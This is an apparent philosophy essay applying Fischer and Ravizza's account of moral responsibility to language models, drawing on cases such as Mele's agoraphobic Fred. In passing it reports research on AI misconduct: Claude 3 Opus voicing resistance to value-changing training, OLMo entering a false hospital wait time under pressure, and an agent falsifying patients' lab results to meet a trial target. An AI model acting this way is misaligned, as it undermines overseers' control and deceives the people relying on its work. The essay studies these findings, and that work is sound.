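A circuit is a group of components inside the network that together perform some step of its processing. Sekatskaya stresses Gurnee and colleagues' finding that Claude handles routine tasks with local processing and problems with several steps in a shared internal workspace. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in that workspace changed the author Claude named but not the language in which it continued a passage. So two prompts containing the same text can depend on different internal processes. If we identify the mechanism with a circuit, we can't tell from the wording of an edit whether the mechanism stays the same, and would have to intervene inside the model to find out.

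Fischer and Ravizza's constraint limits how we may define a circuit. If we define one as the process that outputs refusals, it can't operate without a refusal, so the constraint excludes it for the same reason it excludes "reasoning that ends in shooting the mayor". The constraint would allow a circuit that assesses whether a request is harmful, because that circuit can operate whether the model then refuses or complies.

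Each reply in a conversation depends on the earlier messages, which gives the conversation a continuity that the weights lack. But the conversation is a better candidate for the agent than for the agent's mechanism, because the earlier messages look more like a record of what has happened to the model than a way of making decisions. If they were part of the mechanism, correcting a spelling mistake in the first message of a long exchange would replace the mechanism with a different one.

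### The random seed

Software that samples tokens gets its random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed, it produces the same series of random numbers again. Apart from small rounding differences in the hardware, the output y is then a function of the weights θ, the prompt x and the seed s, with settings such as temperature held constant:

y = f(θ, x, s).

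If we put all three into the mechanism, its operation entails the output, which Fischer and Ravizza's constraint rules out. We have to leave at least one out, and the obvious choice is the part of the prompt that contains the reason, because the reason has to be able to change. The constraint therefore doesn't settle whether to include the seed.

The coin-flipper, the program that ignores the question and answers "yes" or "no" at random, gives the same answer to every question if its seed is held fixed. There is then no scenario in which it does otherwise, so it fails weak reactivity. If the seed may vary, it can change its answer after any edit to the prompt.

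The effect on the imaginary models A and B is just as clear. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if the number is below its probability of refusal. Model A refuses with a probability of 0.30 before the user mentions the restraining order and 0.32 afterwards. It complies with the first request when the number is at least 0.30, and with the same number it refuses the second only if that number is below 0.32. The share of A's compliant runs that the reason would turn into refusals is therefore

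(0.32 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 3%.

With a fresh random number, a refusal would follow 32 per cent of those runs. For model B, whose probability of refusing rises from 0.05 to 0.90, the figure is 89 per cent with the seed fixed and 90 per cent with a fresh number. Fixing the seed therefore removes most of A's apparent reactions and almost none of B's. It works less well for long outputs, because after the first different token the same random numbers apply to a different text. It doesn't help with the hash program, which uses no random numbers.

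This is a good reason to fix the seed in an experiment, but not to count it as part of the mechanism. A seed is not a way of handling reasons, and it would be strange to say that a model has a different kind of mechanism whenever the software picks another number. Cohen argues, on other grounds, that when we compare scenarios we sometimes need to hold fixed other things besides the mechanism. The seed can be one of these, just as a researcher might test two drugs at the same temperature without treating the temperature as part of either drug.

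### Too broad or too narrow

The critic's argument is strongest if the mechanism is the whole network. Any prompt can then supply the one scenario that weak reactivity requires, even a prompt very different from the actual request, such as the one with a thousand worked examples. Requiring the scenario to be close to the actual one would exclude such prompts, but weak reactivity does not require this.

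If we define the mechanism more narrowly, many edits to the prompt replace it, and their results don't count towards weak reactivity. At the extreme, we could identify the mechanism with the exact activations in a single run. Every edit would then replace it, so no model could be weakly reactive. The same would be true of a person if we identified the mechanism with the exact firing of their neurons.

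In general, merging two kinds of mechanism into one can only make weak reactivity easier to meet, because every scenario that counted before still counts and new ones may be added. So someone could choose a broad or narrow kind depending on whether they want models to pass or fail.

The theory requires the same mechanism to be both regularly receptive and weakly reactive to reasons, so the critic can't choose the whole network for reactivity and something narrower for receptivity. Defining the mechanism broadly gives the critic more scenarios in which to find one reaction, but it also brings in every prompt that makes the model recognise reasons in a bizarre pattern, which makes regular receptivity harder to show.

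Cohen suggests that a mechanism consists only of the agent's intrinsic properties, those it has regardless of its surroundings. In support, he points out that someone's distance from the post office has no bearing on their mechanism. Cyr and Tognazzini reply that one irrelevant external property doesn't show that all external properties are irrelevant. Applying Cohen's suggestion to a language model also requires knowing what counts as the agent. The prompt is external if the agent is the trained network, but at least partly internal if the agent is a conversation.

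The purpose of the clause provides a better guide. Cyr and Tognazzini argue that a mechanism's responsiveness explains what happens in other scenarios, rather than the other way round. A changed decision should therefore count only if the features of the process that explain it were also at work in the model's original decision. This excludes steering, and probably the thousand worked examples too, if they create the response to court orders. It probably includes the edit that puts the cat in danger, since that edit contains no guidance on how to choose. The guide leaves personas and bursts of reasoning unsettled, but it can count against either side.

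### The agent as it actually was

Carl Ginet proposes avoiding the problem by dropping mechanisms. In his 2006 paper *Working with Fischer and Ravizza's Account of Moral Responsibility*, he tries to revise the theory for people who believe we are responsible only for what we could have avoided. In the passages that Fischer quotes, Ginet asks whether the agent, as they were at the time of the action, would have recognised and acted on each reason in a suitable pattern. This test is stricter than weak reactivity, which requires the agent to act on only one.

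Ginet thinks his version handles Frankfurt's cases without appealing to mechanisms. Jack's device would have changed Sam if it had intervened, but it didn't, so we should consider the dispositions Sam actually had. Similarly, a sugar cube is soluble even if a machine would coat it in wax whenever it was about to get wet.

Fischer calls this a "very nice suggestion" but worries that the same difficulty will return. To separate the actual agent from that agent's counterparts in other scenarios, Ginet still has to say which changes make the agent relevantly different, and this is as hard as saying which changes replace a mechanism. Fischer doesn't regard the difficulty as fatal to either approach.

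The difficulty returns for language models because it is unclear what "the agent" refers to. Sekatskaya holds that current reasoning models are "emergent agents", and that only future models with lasting continuity and a stable personality will be genuine ones. She recounts an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus wrote that further training might change its values, adding "I don't want to lose core parts of who I am". She takes this as a sign that the model values its own preservation. Since the threat was to its weights, the remark could mean that the agent is the network. It fits equally well if the agent is a character or a set of values, which the same network could lose through training. The remark is also written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the model's behaviour.

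Ginet's phrase "at the time of the action" raises a further problem, because a model that reasons in writing changes its own input. Suppose it would refuse if the user mentioned the restraining order in the request, but not if the same sentence came after three pages of reasoning in favour of helping. The model would then have responded to the reason when it received the request, but not just before it answered. We would have to decide which of these two states of the model performed the action, and the weights can't settle this because they are the same in both.

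## Whether the receptivity and ownership conditions exclude erratic models

If we grant the critic that the whole network is the mechanism, an erratic model is weakly reactive as long as there is some scenario in which it recognises a reason to refuse a request and refuses for that reason, however oddly it behaves otherwise. A defender of Fischer and Ravizza can reply that this is not a problem for their account, because a responsible agent must also recognise reasons in an understandable pattern and have taken responsibility for its mechanism.

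Fischer and Ravizza themselves use ownership this way. They imagine Mary, a strong supporter of the right to abortion, in whom a surgeon secretly implants preferences that make her oppose it. Her new outlook responds to reasons, since she would support the right again if she recognised good reason to. They still hold that she isn't responsible, at least at first, because she hasn't taken responsibility for the new mechanism. They reach the same verdict about Judith, although she too would resist her implanted urge if she had a strong enough reason. Whether the theory also excludes erratic language models depends on what causes their erratic behaviour.

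### Erratic recognition

The coin-flipper doesn't even get as far as regular receptivity. It recognises nothing, so it fails the third clause of weak reactivity.

A language model could be weakly reactive to reasons and still fail regular receptivity. Suppose a model says that a restraining order is a sufficient reason not to explain how to open a lock when the user writes "flat", but denies this when the user writes "apartment". It also says that a past threat against the tenant would be a sufficient reason to refuse, but that a past assault would not. On one occasion it may have recognised the order as a reason and refused because of it, which is enough for weak reactivity. But an interviewer could make no more sense of its views than of the ticket buyer who objects to $5 million and not to $6 million, so the model fails regular receptivity and the defender's reply succeeds.

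Much of the evidence on prompt sensitivity concerns failures of receptivity. When GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on who was at fault in a quarrel because the instructions were in a different place in the prompt, it changed its judgement of the reasons. That counts mainly against its receptivity, and only indirectly against its reactivity.

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how steady such judgements are in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model read short stories about people under pressure to break a moral norm and said which of several options the person should choose. Rewording a story changed the chosen option 30 per cent of the time, and changed whether the model endorsed breaking the norm 20 per cent of the time. These figures don't settle whether OLMo fails regular receptivity, because Fischer and Ravizza set no exact limit on lapses. It would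 also matter where the changes occur, since switching between two defensible options is less puzzling than approving of fraud in one wording and condemning it in another.

### Steady recognition and erratic action

Imagine a model D that always gives sensible answers about reasons. However a question about the restraining order is worded, it answers that the danger to the tenant is a sufficient reason to refuse. It ranks an assault above a threat and a threat above a nuisance. But when someone actually asks for help with the lock, whether it refuses depends on the wording. If the user writes "flat", mentioning the order raises its probability of refusal from 0.05 to 0.90, and it refuses because of the danger. If the user writes "apartment", mentioning the order leaves the probability at 0.05.

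D passes regular receptivity because its pattern of recognition is faultless. It is weakly reactive because of what it does when the user writes "flat". Neither condition limits how often an agent may fail to act on the reasons it recognises, so the responsiveness requirement can exclude D only if it includes a stricter condition on reactivity.

Fischer and Ravizza could accept this result and call D a candidate for blame when it helps the user into the apartment. On their doctrine that reactivity is all of a piece, D could have acted on the reason, just as the weak-willed shoplifter could have. But the shoplifter's lapse makes sense because he wanted the goods, and the word "apartment" gives D no such motive. If the interviewer asked why it had helped this time, D could not give an answer that fitted its values. The theory requires an understandable pattern in the agent's recognition of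 reasons, but not in its failures to act on them.

The defender can also question whether the same mechanism produces D's interview answers and handles the request. The theory tests the mechanism that produces the action, and a model might discuss reasons through one mechanism and act through another. If the second mechanism doesn't register the danger when the prompt contains "apartment", D fails receptivity regardless of its interview answers. Those answers would look just as good either way, so excluding D on this ground would require evidence about what happens inside it when it acts.

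### What models judge right and what they do

D is imaginary, but several recent experiments compare what models say is right with what they do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* tested 13 models on six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. The researchers asked the models to answer directly, reason step by step, or respond as a moral philosopher. They collected three responses each time, more than 600 in all. Another model sorted each justification into one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. These run from avoiding punishment, through respect for rules and social expectations, to abstract principles such as universal rights.

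*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* placed 86 per cent of the models' justifications in the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent for typical human adults. Their average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas. The paper concludes that the models apply the same rhetoric to every problem without reasoning about it. If so, they would lack receptivity, because an agent that recognises reasons should distinguish a broken promise from a runaway trolley.

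But a stage describes the kind of justification and leaves open which reasons it contains. An appeal to the sick wife's right to life and an appeal to a patient's right to the truth can both count as stage five. The models also distinguished between at least some of the dilemmas, since they nearly always broke the rule in the trolley problem and nearly always followed it when a doctor had to decide whether to tell a patient the truth.

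The same paper found that models' justifications and choices were associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models combined high-stage justifications with choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained to reason. This mismatch doesn't show that a model acted against the reasons it gave, though it looks like D's problem. The comparison assumes that each stage favours a particular choice, but in Kohlberg's scheme people can defend either choice at any stage.

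Reblitz-Richardson avoids this difficulty by comparing each model's choice with its own judgement of the same case. In one story, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and if the figure is below 30, the hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo consistently chose to enter the true figure. When told "You are Dana" in a separate conversation, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. When the researcher removed the bonus and the threat to the jobs, the false figure was no longer its majority choice.

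The main results come from 136 scenarios that the researcher selected because OLMo's behaviour in them was mixed or contradicted its judgement. In 19 per cent of these, OLMo usually took an action that it had rejected in its own judgement, compared with 10 per cent in versions without the pressure. Because of this selection, neither figure estimates how often OLMo does this in general, and the uncertainty range for the difference extends to zero. The model's probabilities give a more precise result, with the pressure widening the gap between acting and judging by 5.4 percentage points. The gap widened by 7.9 points in the 67 scenarios where OLMo had picked the same option in all four wordings of the question, so wavering judgement alone does not explain it.

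These probabilities also bear on whether judging and acting involve the same mechanism. OLMo wrote out its reasoning before judging, but had to act by immediately naming a letter. Under pressure, it was 18 points more likely to favour the wrong option when acting than when judging, and the gap was still 12 points without pressure. When OLMo also had to judge immediately, the gap under pressure fell to about 8 points. So perhaps half of the original gap comes from the difference between a snap decision and a considered one, which the defender could treat as two mechanisms. The rest is harder to explain this way.

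Reasoning about the stakes before acting also brought OLMo's choices closer to its judgement, but it did so by moving the model towards whatever rule the story stated. This happened even in a separate set of stories where following a written rule harmed an absent third party. Reasoning therefore made OLMo's choices agree more with the rule, which is less than responding to the reasons behind it.

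Not every model has the gap. On a wider set of 586 scenarios, which the researcher did not select by any model's behaviour, pressure widened the gap by 1.8 points in OLMo and 2.8 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had no detectable effect in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, which had to answer without reasoning. Tulu 3 and Meta's model started from the same weights and differ only in their later training, so later training alone can apparently produce or prevent such a gap.

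The gap between knowing and doing may be larger when models carry out long tasks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that it "widens sharply" once models act as autonomous agents. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks in which they could reach a target only by breaking a rule. One model had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file were eligible. It rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 after describing them in its reasoning as probable "data entry errors". Serious violations occurred in 62.8 per cent of Grok 4.20's runs and in none of Claude Opus 4.7's.

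In the benchmark, models also often judged their own conduct unethical afterwards. This shows that they could recognise the reason in hindsight, but not that they recognised it when they acted. The model that falsified the patients' records had persuaded itself, or at least written, that it was correcting mistakes. If it did not recognise that it was falsifying them, its failure was one of receptivity.

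None of these experiments quite found a model like D. A bonus that saves three jobs is a temptation, and it even gives Dana a reason of sorts, so OLMo's false entry resembles the shoplifter's theft more than D's response to the word "apartment". An experiment by Strakhov and Claude, which Reblitz-Richardson describes, comes closer because it added no pressure. Nine models considered dilemmas about AI ethics, first in theory and then as agents with tools, and the two choices differed in 47.6 per cent of 351 pairs. But the experiment took only one random sample in each mode and did not measure how often repeating a question would change the answer, so chance may account for many of the differences.

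Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), however, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and then 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on people's requests for advice, in *Knowing But Not Doing*. The values the models professed on the questionnaire correlated only weakly with the values their choices expressed, at 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for 47 human participants was 0.41, so a theory that excluded models on this ground would probably exclude most people too.

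When Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts, the models' professed values varied by 9.3 per cent and the values expressed in their choices by only 2.5 per cent. In D, by contrast, the choices vary while the professed values stay the same. The small variation in Huang's models' choices is reassuring about their conduct, but less than it seems, because the figures describe how often a model favoured each value across thousands of questions. If a new wording moved a hundred choices from security to benevolence and a hundred others from benevolence to security, the totals would stay the same.

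A weak correlation also doesn't always mean that a model acts against reasons it recognises. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles a model states in general terms from its choices in detailed situations, and the two can justifiably differ. Someone who ranks honesty above loyalty may still have good reason to keep a friend's secret. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the way researchers elicit preferences affects the gap they find. Asking about the same case twice, as Reblitz-Richardson does, is a better test of whether a model acts on the reasons it recognises. To find a model like D, researchers would also have to vary irrelevant wording in the request for action and check that the judgement stayed the same.

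### Taking responsibility

If receptivity doesn't exclude D, ownership still might. Fischer holds that people acquire the beliefs that make a mechanism their own in the course of their moral education. In his and Ravizza's account, there are three conditions:

1. The agent sees itself as the source of its behaviour, in the sense that its choices and actions have effects in the world.
2. It accepts that it is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of how it acts.
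3. It holds both of these views on the basis of appropriate evidence.

A sailor who knows that the rudder is broken fails the first condition, because he no longer sees his choices as steering the boat. An addict who takes a drug because he believes it is futile to resist also fails it. Mele's character Phil fails only the second condition. Phil has concluded that nobody is really responsible for anything, but he continues to deliberate and to care about other people's welfare. The original theory implies that he is therefore no longer responsible for what he does, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

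In 2006 Fischer said he was unsure about Phil but willing to consider dropping the second condition, that agents regard themselves as open to blame. Agents would then own a mechanism if they saw their choices as effective and had good evidence for this. He conceded that this account would no longer match what people ordinarily mean by taking responsibility. The change would also make ownership easier for a language model.

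Ownership is a poor way to separate D from a steady model. An agent takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, and the three conditions don't mention how consistently that mechanism turns reasons into action. If no language model has beliefs about itself, ownership excludes both D and model B, which reliably refuses when it learns of the restraining order. If models can have such beliefs, D could have them too. Its choices do have effects, since a user who gets the instructions can open the door.

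D's erratic conduct could matter if D had evidence of it. If D learned that the word "apartment" cuts its decisions off from its judgement, it might see itself much as the addict does, as a bystander to its own actions, and fail the first condition. If it had plenty of evidence of this and ignored it, it might fail the third. But a model that has never seen records of its behaviour in other conversations would have no such evidence, and could own its mechanism despite being just as erratic.

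Training by developers doesn't rule out ownership either. It can be compared to Mary's surgery, since the model didn't choose its values, but Fischer and Ravizza allow that Mary might take responsibility for her new outlook, perhaps soon after the operation, by finding out about the surgery and accepting the result. The same should be true of a model that can form the right beliefs.

### A model's statements about itself

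A model can write "I made that mistake and I take responsibility for it," but Fischer and Ravizza would not accept the sentence alone as proof of ownership. They distinguish having an attitude from "merely mouthing certain words" when they discuss whether Phil can respect people while rejecting the beliefs that respect involves. A model's training text is full of human apologies, and its developers may have rewarded it for sounding accountable. It could produce the sentence without believing it, and a different system prompt might make it deny all responsibility.

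The belief is difficult to detect directly. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) discusses two methods in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. One reads beliefs from a model's activations, but the probes he considers fail even when a sentence is simply negated. The other treats the probability that a model will assent to a statement as the model's confidence that the statement is true. This works only if the model aims solely to report the truth. If it also aims to please or to protect someone's feelings, the probability measures what it is likely to say rather than what it believes.

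The third condition also requires the belief to rest on evidence. Most chatbots receive little evidence of what follows from their answers. A model that uses tools can receive more. If it deletes a file and a later check shows that the file is missing, the conversation contains evidence that its output changed something. If such a model can have beliefs at all, it might meet the first and third conditions, at least while the conversation lasts. These are the only two conditions that remain if Fischer drops the second.

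Conduct may be better evidence than self-description. Fleig-Goldstein adopts the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's view that someone committed to a norm must be prepared to accept criticism for breaking it and to try to do better. A researcher could tell D that it had helped a dangerous user into an apartment, then see whether it refused the next such request, whatever word the user chose. The researcher would also need to criticise D for things it had done correctly, because giving way to every complaint would show deference rather than commitment to the norm.

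Fleig-Goldstein proposes a more demanding test, meta-reflection, which is the capacity to keep pursuing an aim as well as one's resources allow by changing how one thinks when those resources change. A tired driver who slows down because her reactions have become unreliable shows this commitment to safety. A researcher could similarly shorten the reasoning a model may write and see whether it uses what remains to consider the danger to the tenant. Success would be evidence of a commitment to the tenant's safety, but it would not establish that the model sees itself as the source of its actions, which Fischer and Ravizza require and this test does not measure.

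## Human agents who would react only to an extreme reason

Regular receptivity and ownership may both fail to exclude model D, which acts on the restraining order only when the user writes "flat". D counts as reactive under the one-scenario rule. Philosophers criticised that rule long before anyone applied it to language models, with people in mind whom almost nothing would move.

### Fred and the fire

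Alfred Mele raised the problem in 2000 with the case of Fred, which Fischer and Ravizza retell in their reply. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he hasn't left his house in ten years, although his family has often tried to persuade him and offered him many incentives. He isn't responsible for having the phobia. He stays home even on the day of his daughter's wedding. But he is more afraid of raging fires than of going outside, so if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding.

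The fire would have been a sufficient reason to leave, and Fred would have recognised it and left because of it. Mele stipulates that the reason would have caused the action in the right sort of way, which rules out deviant causation. So if the same kind of mechanism would have operated, Fred is weakly reactive. He presumably also understands that a daughter's wedding is a good reason to go out. If he owns his mechanism as well, the theory makes him responsible for staying in. Mele doubts that he is, because only something as frightening as a raging fire would make him leave. Waller (2014), in *Revising Reasons Reactivity*, also treats the case as a problem and refines the reactivity condition in response.

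The weak-willed shoplifter who would put the goods back if he saw a guard passes the test in the same way as Fred. Plenty of other things would probably stop the shoplifter too, such as a camera or a disapproving friend, but weak reactivity does not take this difference from Fred into account.

### A strong urge and an irresistible one

Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible. Their condition for responsibility excludes people with irresistible urges or manipulated brains, but they hold that Fred could resist his strong urge to stay in. The comparison assumes that neither Fred nor these people are to blame for the state they are in. Someone who drinks too much and then loses control can be responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

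Fred clearly differs from a puppet, and Mele doesn't deny it. He asks whether Fred should be classed with ordinary people who give in to temptation. Calling Fred's urge resistible doesn't settle this question. The evidence that he could resist it is that he would leave in a fire, and Mele objects that this evidence is too weak.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Fred's fear holds him back with a force of 90, a fire would drive him out with a force of 100, and the wedding draws him with a force of 20. The fact that he would leave in a fire shows that some reason can outweigh his fear, but not that the wedding can.

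However, the same picture applies to the shoplifter, whose desire for the goods was stronger than his moral scruples. If acting on the stronger motive proved that a person couldn't have acted on the weaker one, nobody could ever be responsible for giving in to temptation. Fischer and Ravizza can therefore reply that the numbers measure what Fred would do, not what he is able to do. Mele's best evidence of inability is that Fred has failed for ten years, despite many attempts to help him, whereas most shoplifters have resisted temptation at some time. This record is strong evidence, though not proof, that the wedding could not have moved him.

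### The reason Fred actually had

Michael McKenna's objection, raised in 2000 and developed in 2005, would apply even if the fire were a less extreme reason. If we blame Fred, we blame him for staying in despite the wedding. Why should we judge whether he could have reacted to the wedding by how he would react to a fire?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* presents the objection in terms of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Fischer and Ravizza want their theory to work even if determinism is true. But in a deterministic world, an agent who ignored a reason would also ignore it in the nearest scenario that contains the same reason. The theory then has to use a different reason to show that the agent is reactive, although we blame the agent for ignoring this one. The Encyclopedia calls this ironic but leaves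 open whether it is grounds for rejecting the theory.

Even if determinism is true, Fred might have gone out for the wedding if he had believed that the streets would be empty. McKenna mentions a suggestion of this kind by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, who would keep the reason the same and vary the agent's background beliefs. McKenna considers it very similar to his own point. A scenario in which Fred goes out for the wedding would be much better evidence about how he responds to that reason than any scenario involving a fire. But weak reactivity doesn't require such a scenario, so Fred meets the condition whether or not one exists.

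Pereboom (2006), in *Reasons-responsiveness, alternative possibilities, and manipulation arguments against compatibilism*, imagines the same complaint from a man called Brown, who considered an incentive to do otherwise and didn't act on it. Brown protests that his mechanism "did not—and could not—have responded to the actual incentive". Pereboom suggests replying that the mechanism did respond to the incentive to do what Brown did. Fischer (2006), in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, rejects this reply because it doesn't address the worry. Fred would learn only that he had responded to his fear, when he wanted to know whether he could have responded to the wedding.

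Todd and Tognazzini find a similar gap in the conditions for receptivity. Their character Tony slaps you across the face to amuse a friend. He recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't recognise yours. Regular receptivity allows some lapses, so Tony may well satisfy it. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see. Todd and Tognazzini argue that Fischer and Ravizza's conditions test whether a mechanism works properly in general but don't connect that mechanism to the agent's actual circumstances.

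### A general power to react

Fischer tries to supply this connection for reactivity. He grants that if determinism is true, Brown could not have acted on the incentive. But he holds that Brown's mechanism still had a general power to do so, a power "keyed to" the incentive Brown ignored. Fischer thus requires that the action come from a mechanism with a general capacity to respond to reasons, and that this capacity extend to the actual incentive. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace requires only that Brown possess such a general capacity while he acts.

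A mechanism can have a power that the agent is in no position to use. A pianist in a room without a piano can't play a sonata, but still has the ability to play it. Fischer's reply therefore explains how Brown could have had the relevant power in a deterministic world, but doesn't establish that he had it. Someone who has learned one tune by heart can play the piano in a sense, but we can't infer from hearing that tune that they could play the sonata. Similarly, Fred's response to the fire might not show that he could respond to other reasons.

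To rule this out, Fischer and Ravizza rely on their doctrine that reactivity is all of a piece, and infer that Fred's mechanism can respond even to the wedding. Fischer later notes that someone who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular context. This makes the doctrine compatible with Fred's ten years indoors, but also hard to test, because any failure to react could reflect difficulty rather than inability. McKenna asked why we should infer one power from the other, and the doctrine contains no explanation, only the assertion that we may.

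Fischer and Ravizza's discussion of addiction adds to the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their book describes an addict, also called Brown, who takes a highly pleasurable drug called Plezu. They consider an agent who reacts differently only when a strong reason gives him "considerably more energy or focus", and conclude that a different mechanism must then be at work. McKenna objects that they have no basis for this conclusion, since a single mechanism might be able to react to strong reasons but not to weak ones. Reactivity would then not be all of a piece.

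A burning house would presumably give Fred a burst of energy too. If the burst activates a new mechanism, his response to the fire doesn't show anything about the mechanism that kept him at home. He may then fail weak reactivity, and the theory would imply, as Mele believes, that he isn't responsible. But Fischer and Ravizza count Fred as responsible, so they have to say that his mechanism would stay the same in a fire. They then need to explain how Fred differs from the addict, and give some evidence that a mechanism that reacts to a fire could also react to a wedding invitation.

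### Responsible without being blameworthy

Fischer and Ravizza wouldn't blame Fred for missing the wedding. They distinguish responsibility from blameworthiness, so he can be responsible even if his daughter ought not to resent him. Fischer calls responsibility the "gateway" to blameworthiness. Whether a responsible person deserves blame also depends on factors like how they acquired their values and how hard it was to resist their desires.

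In an early example of Fischer's, a robber threatens to shoot a bank teller. Fischer holds that if the threat gives the teller an irresistible urge to hand over the money, the teller plausibly isn't responsible for doing so. A second teller who hands it over without such an urge is responsible, but not necessarily blameworthy. This example doesn't help much with Fred, since handing over the money was probably the right thing to do and needs no excuse. In a later example, which is closer to Fred's case, a woman kills her husband after years of brutal abuse, under coercion that falls short of compulsion. Fischer finds it at least plausible that she is responsible and acted wrongly but isn't blameworthy, though he acknowledges that the example is contentious.

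Pereboom rejects this combination. He argues that, in the sense that matters to debates about free will, an agent is responsible for an action only if they would deserve blame just for having done it, if they understood that it was wrong. So if Fred understood that he was wrong to stay in, calling him responsible would mean that he deserved blame. Fischer replies that this isn't clearly the only sense at issue, and that it is at least as plausible to understand responsibility as being an apt candidate for resentment and similar attitudes.

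If we accept Fischer's sense, the only remaining dispute about Fred is whether to call him responsible, since nobody blames him. But Mele's point that one extreme reason is too little then applies to blame. Fischer and Ravizza suggest this when they write that the drastic incentive Fred needs could help shape a theory of blameworthiness, which they leave for future work. Until someone supplies that theory, weak reactivity can't explain why we blame the shoplifter and not Fred, because both have it.

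Fischer writes that responsibility is "messy around the edges" and that a theory that handles the clear cases well may give jarring results in a few difficult ones. He is also open to a stronger condition on reactivity.

### Fred compared with an erratic model

Fred reacts to too few reasons. An erratic model may react to many, but it also changes its decision in response to things that aren't reasons. The table compares Fred with model C, the imaginary model that reacts strongly to both the restraining order and the word "apartment". The figures for Fred and for model C's extreme reason are new assumptions.

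| Situation | Fred goes out | Model C refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No special reason | 0% | 5% |
| An ordinary sufficient reason | 0% (the wedding) | 90% (the restraining order) |
| An extreme reason | 100% (the fire) | 99% (a plan to kill the tenant) |
| An irrelevant change | 0% (a different colour of invitation) | 60% ("apartment" for "flat") |

If we required agents to react to ordinary sufficient reasons at least half the time, Fred would fail and C would pass easily. If we instead required that an irrelevant change alter the probability of an action by no more than 10 percentage points, C would fail, because the word "apartment" raises its probability of refusal by 55 points. Fred would pass, since he stays at home whatever the colour of the invitation.

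McKenna's and Pereboom's discussions suggest requiring that an agent be able to react to the actual reason, but this wouldn't exclude model D either. When D ignores the restraining order because the user wrote "apartment", there is a scenario differing by one irrelevant word in which D refuses because of the same order. This is evidence that D can react to the actual reason, and we have no such evidence for Fred.

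Another remedy would be to require an understandable pattern in what agents do as well as in what they recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Matilda, who would stop waltzing for $1,000 but not for $1,001 or any other sum, and concludes that she isn't appropriately responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's definition would not exclude her if she saw that $1,001 was a better reason to stop. Requiring a pattern in action would exclude both Matilda and D. It would not exclude Fred, because it is easy to understand a man who leaves his house only to escape something he fears more than the street.

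Fischer and Ravizza's appeal to blameworthiness also works better for Fred than for D. Fred has an excuse because leaving the house would have been extremely hard for him. D faces no comparable difficulty when the user writes "apartment". If D also owned its mechanism, it would be responsible under the theory, and difficulty would not excuse it. D would then be judged more harshly than Fred, although its conduct seems less under its control than his. This would be awkward for Fischer, who intends guidance control to separate even a heavily manipulated person from "a mere robot".

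Language models can have Fred's fault too. In the study by Pattison and colleagues, some of the models that refused to help break unjust rules might have helped only in an emergency. A model could also be unresponsive to good reasons but easily swayed by wording, so a researcher who finds that trivial edits don't change its refusals would still have to test whether ordinary good reasons do.

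## Stronger reactivity requirements compared

The one-scenario rule counts both Fred and model D as reactive, although Fred reacts to almost nothing and D's reaction depends on whether the user writes "flat" or "apartment". Philosophers have proposed several stricter rules, mostly with people like Fred in mind. A plausible rule must also count the weak-willed shoplifter as responsible, because we blame people who give in to ordinary temptation.

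In the notation used for strong reasons-responsiveness, an agent is weakly reactive if

for some w: S(w), M(w), R(w) and A(w).

Weak reactivity requires at least one scenario in which there is a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason and acts on it. A stricter rule can require more such scenarios, require scenarios closer to the actual one, or limit which reasons count. It can also avoid using scenarios altogether.

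### How often the agent reacts

The smallest change would be to require more than one reaction. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson 2012) reports that McKenna suggested this in 2005 under the name "weaker reactivity". This changes little unless the scenarios have to differ in some important way. Fred would leave for a fire in the kitchen and for a fire in the hall, and a model that refuses a request for a good reason will probably refuse it again if the user adds a comma.

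In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) require much more than weak reactivity. They criticise a kind of argument that goes back to Immanuel Kant, who asks whether a man who calls his lust irresistible would still give in to it if he would be hanged immediately afterwards. The legal scholar Stephen Morse makes the same point about an addict with a gun to his head. Brink and Nelkin reply that some people may be able to resist only under such a threat, and that we should then excuse them, at least in part, for failing to resist without it.

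On their alternative, an agent who has sufficient reason to act "regularly recognizes the reason and conforms her behavior to it". They leave "regularly" vague on purpose. One way to make it precise is to set a minimum proportion p:

(scenarios with S, M, R and A) / (scenarios with S and M) ≥ p.

Brink and Nelkin also suggest that, to decide whether fear excuses someone from a duty, we may want to consider only scenarios in which they face fears of a similar kind or size. For Fred, these would include other weddings, funerals and job interviews, but not the fire, in which a greater fear drives him out.

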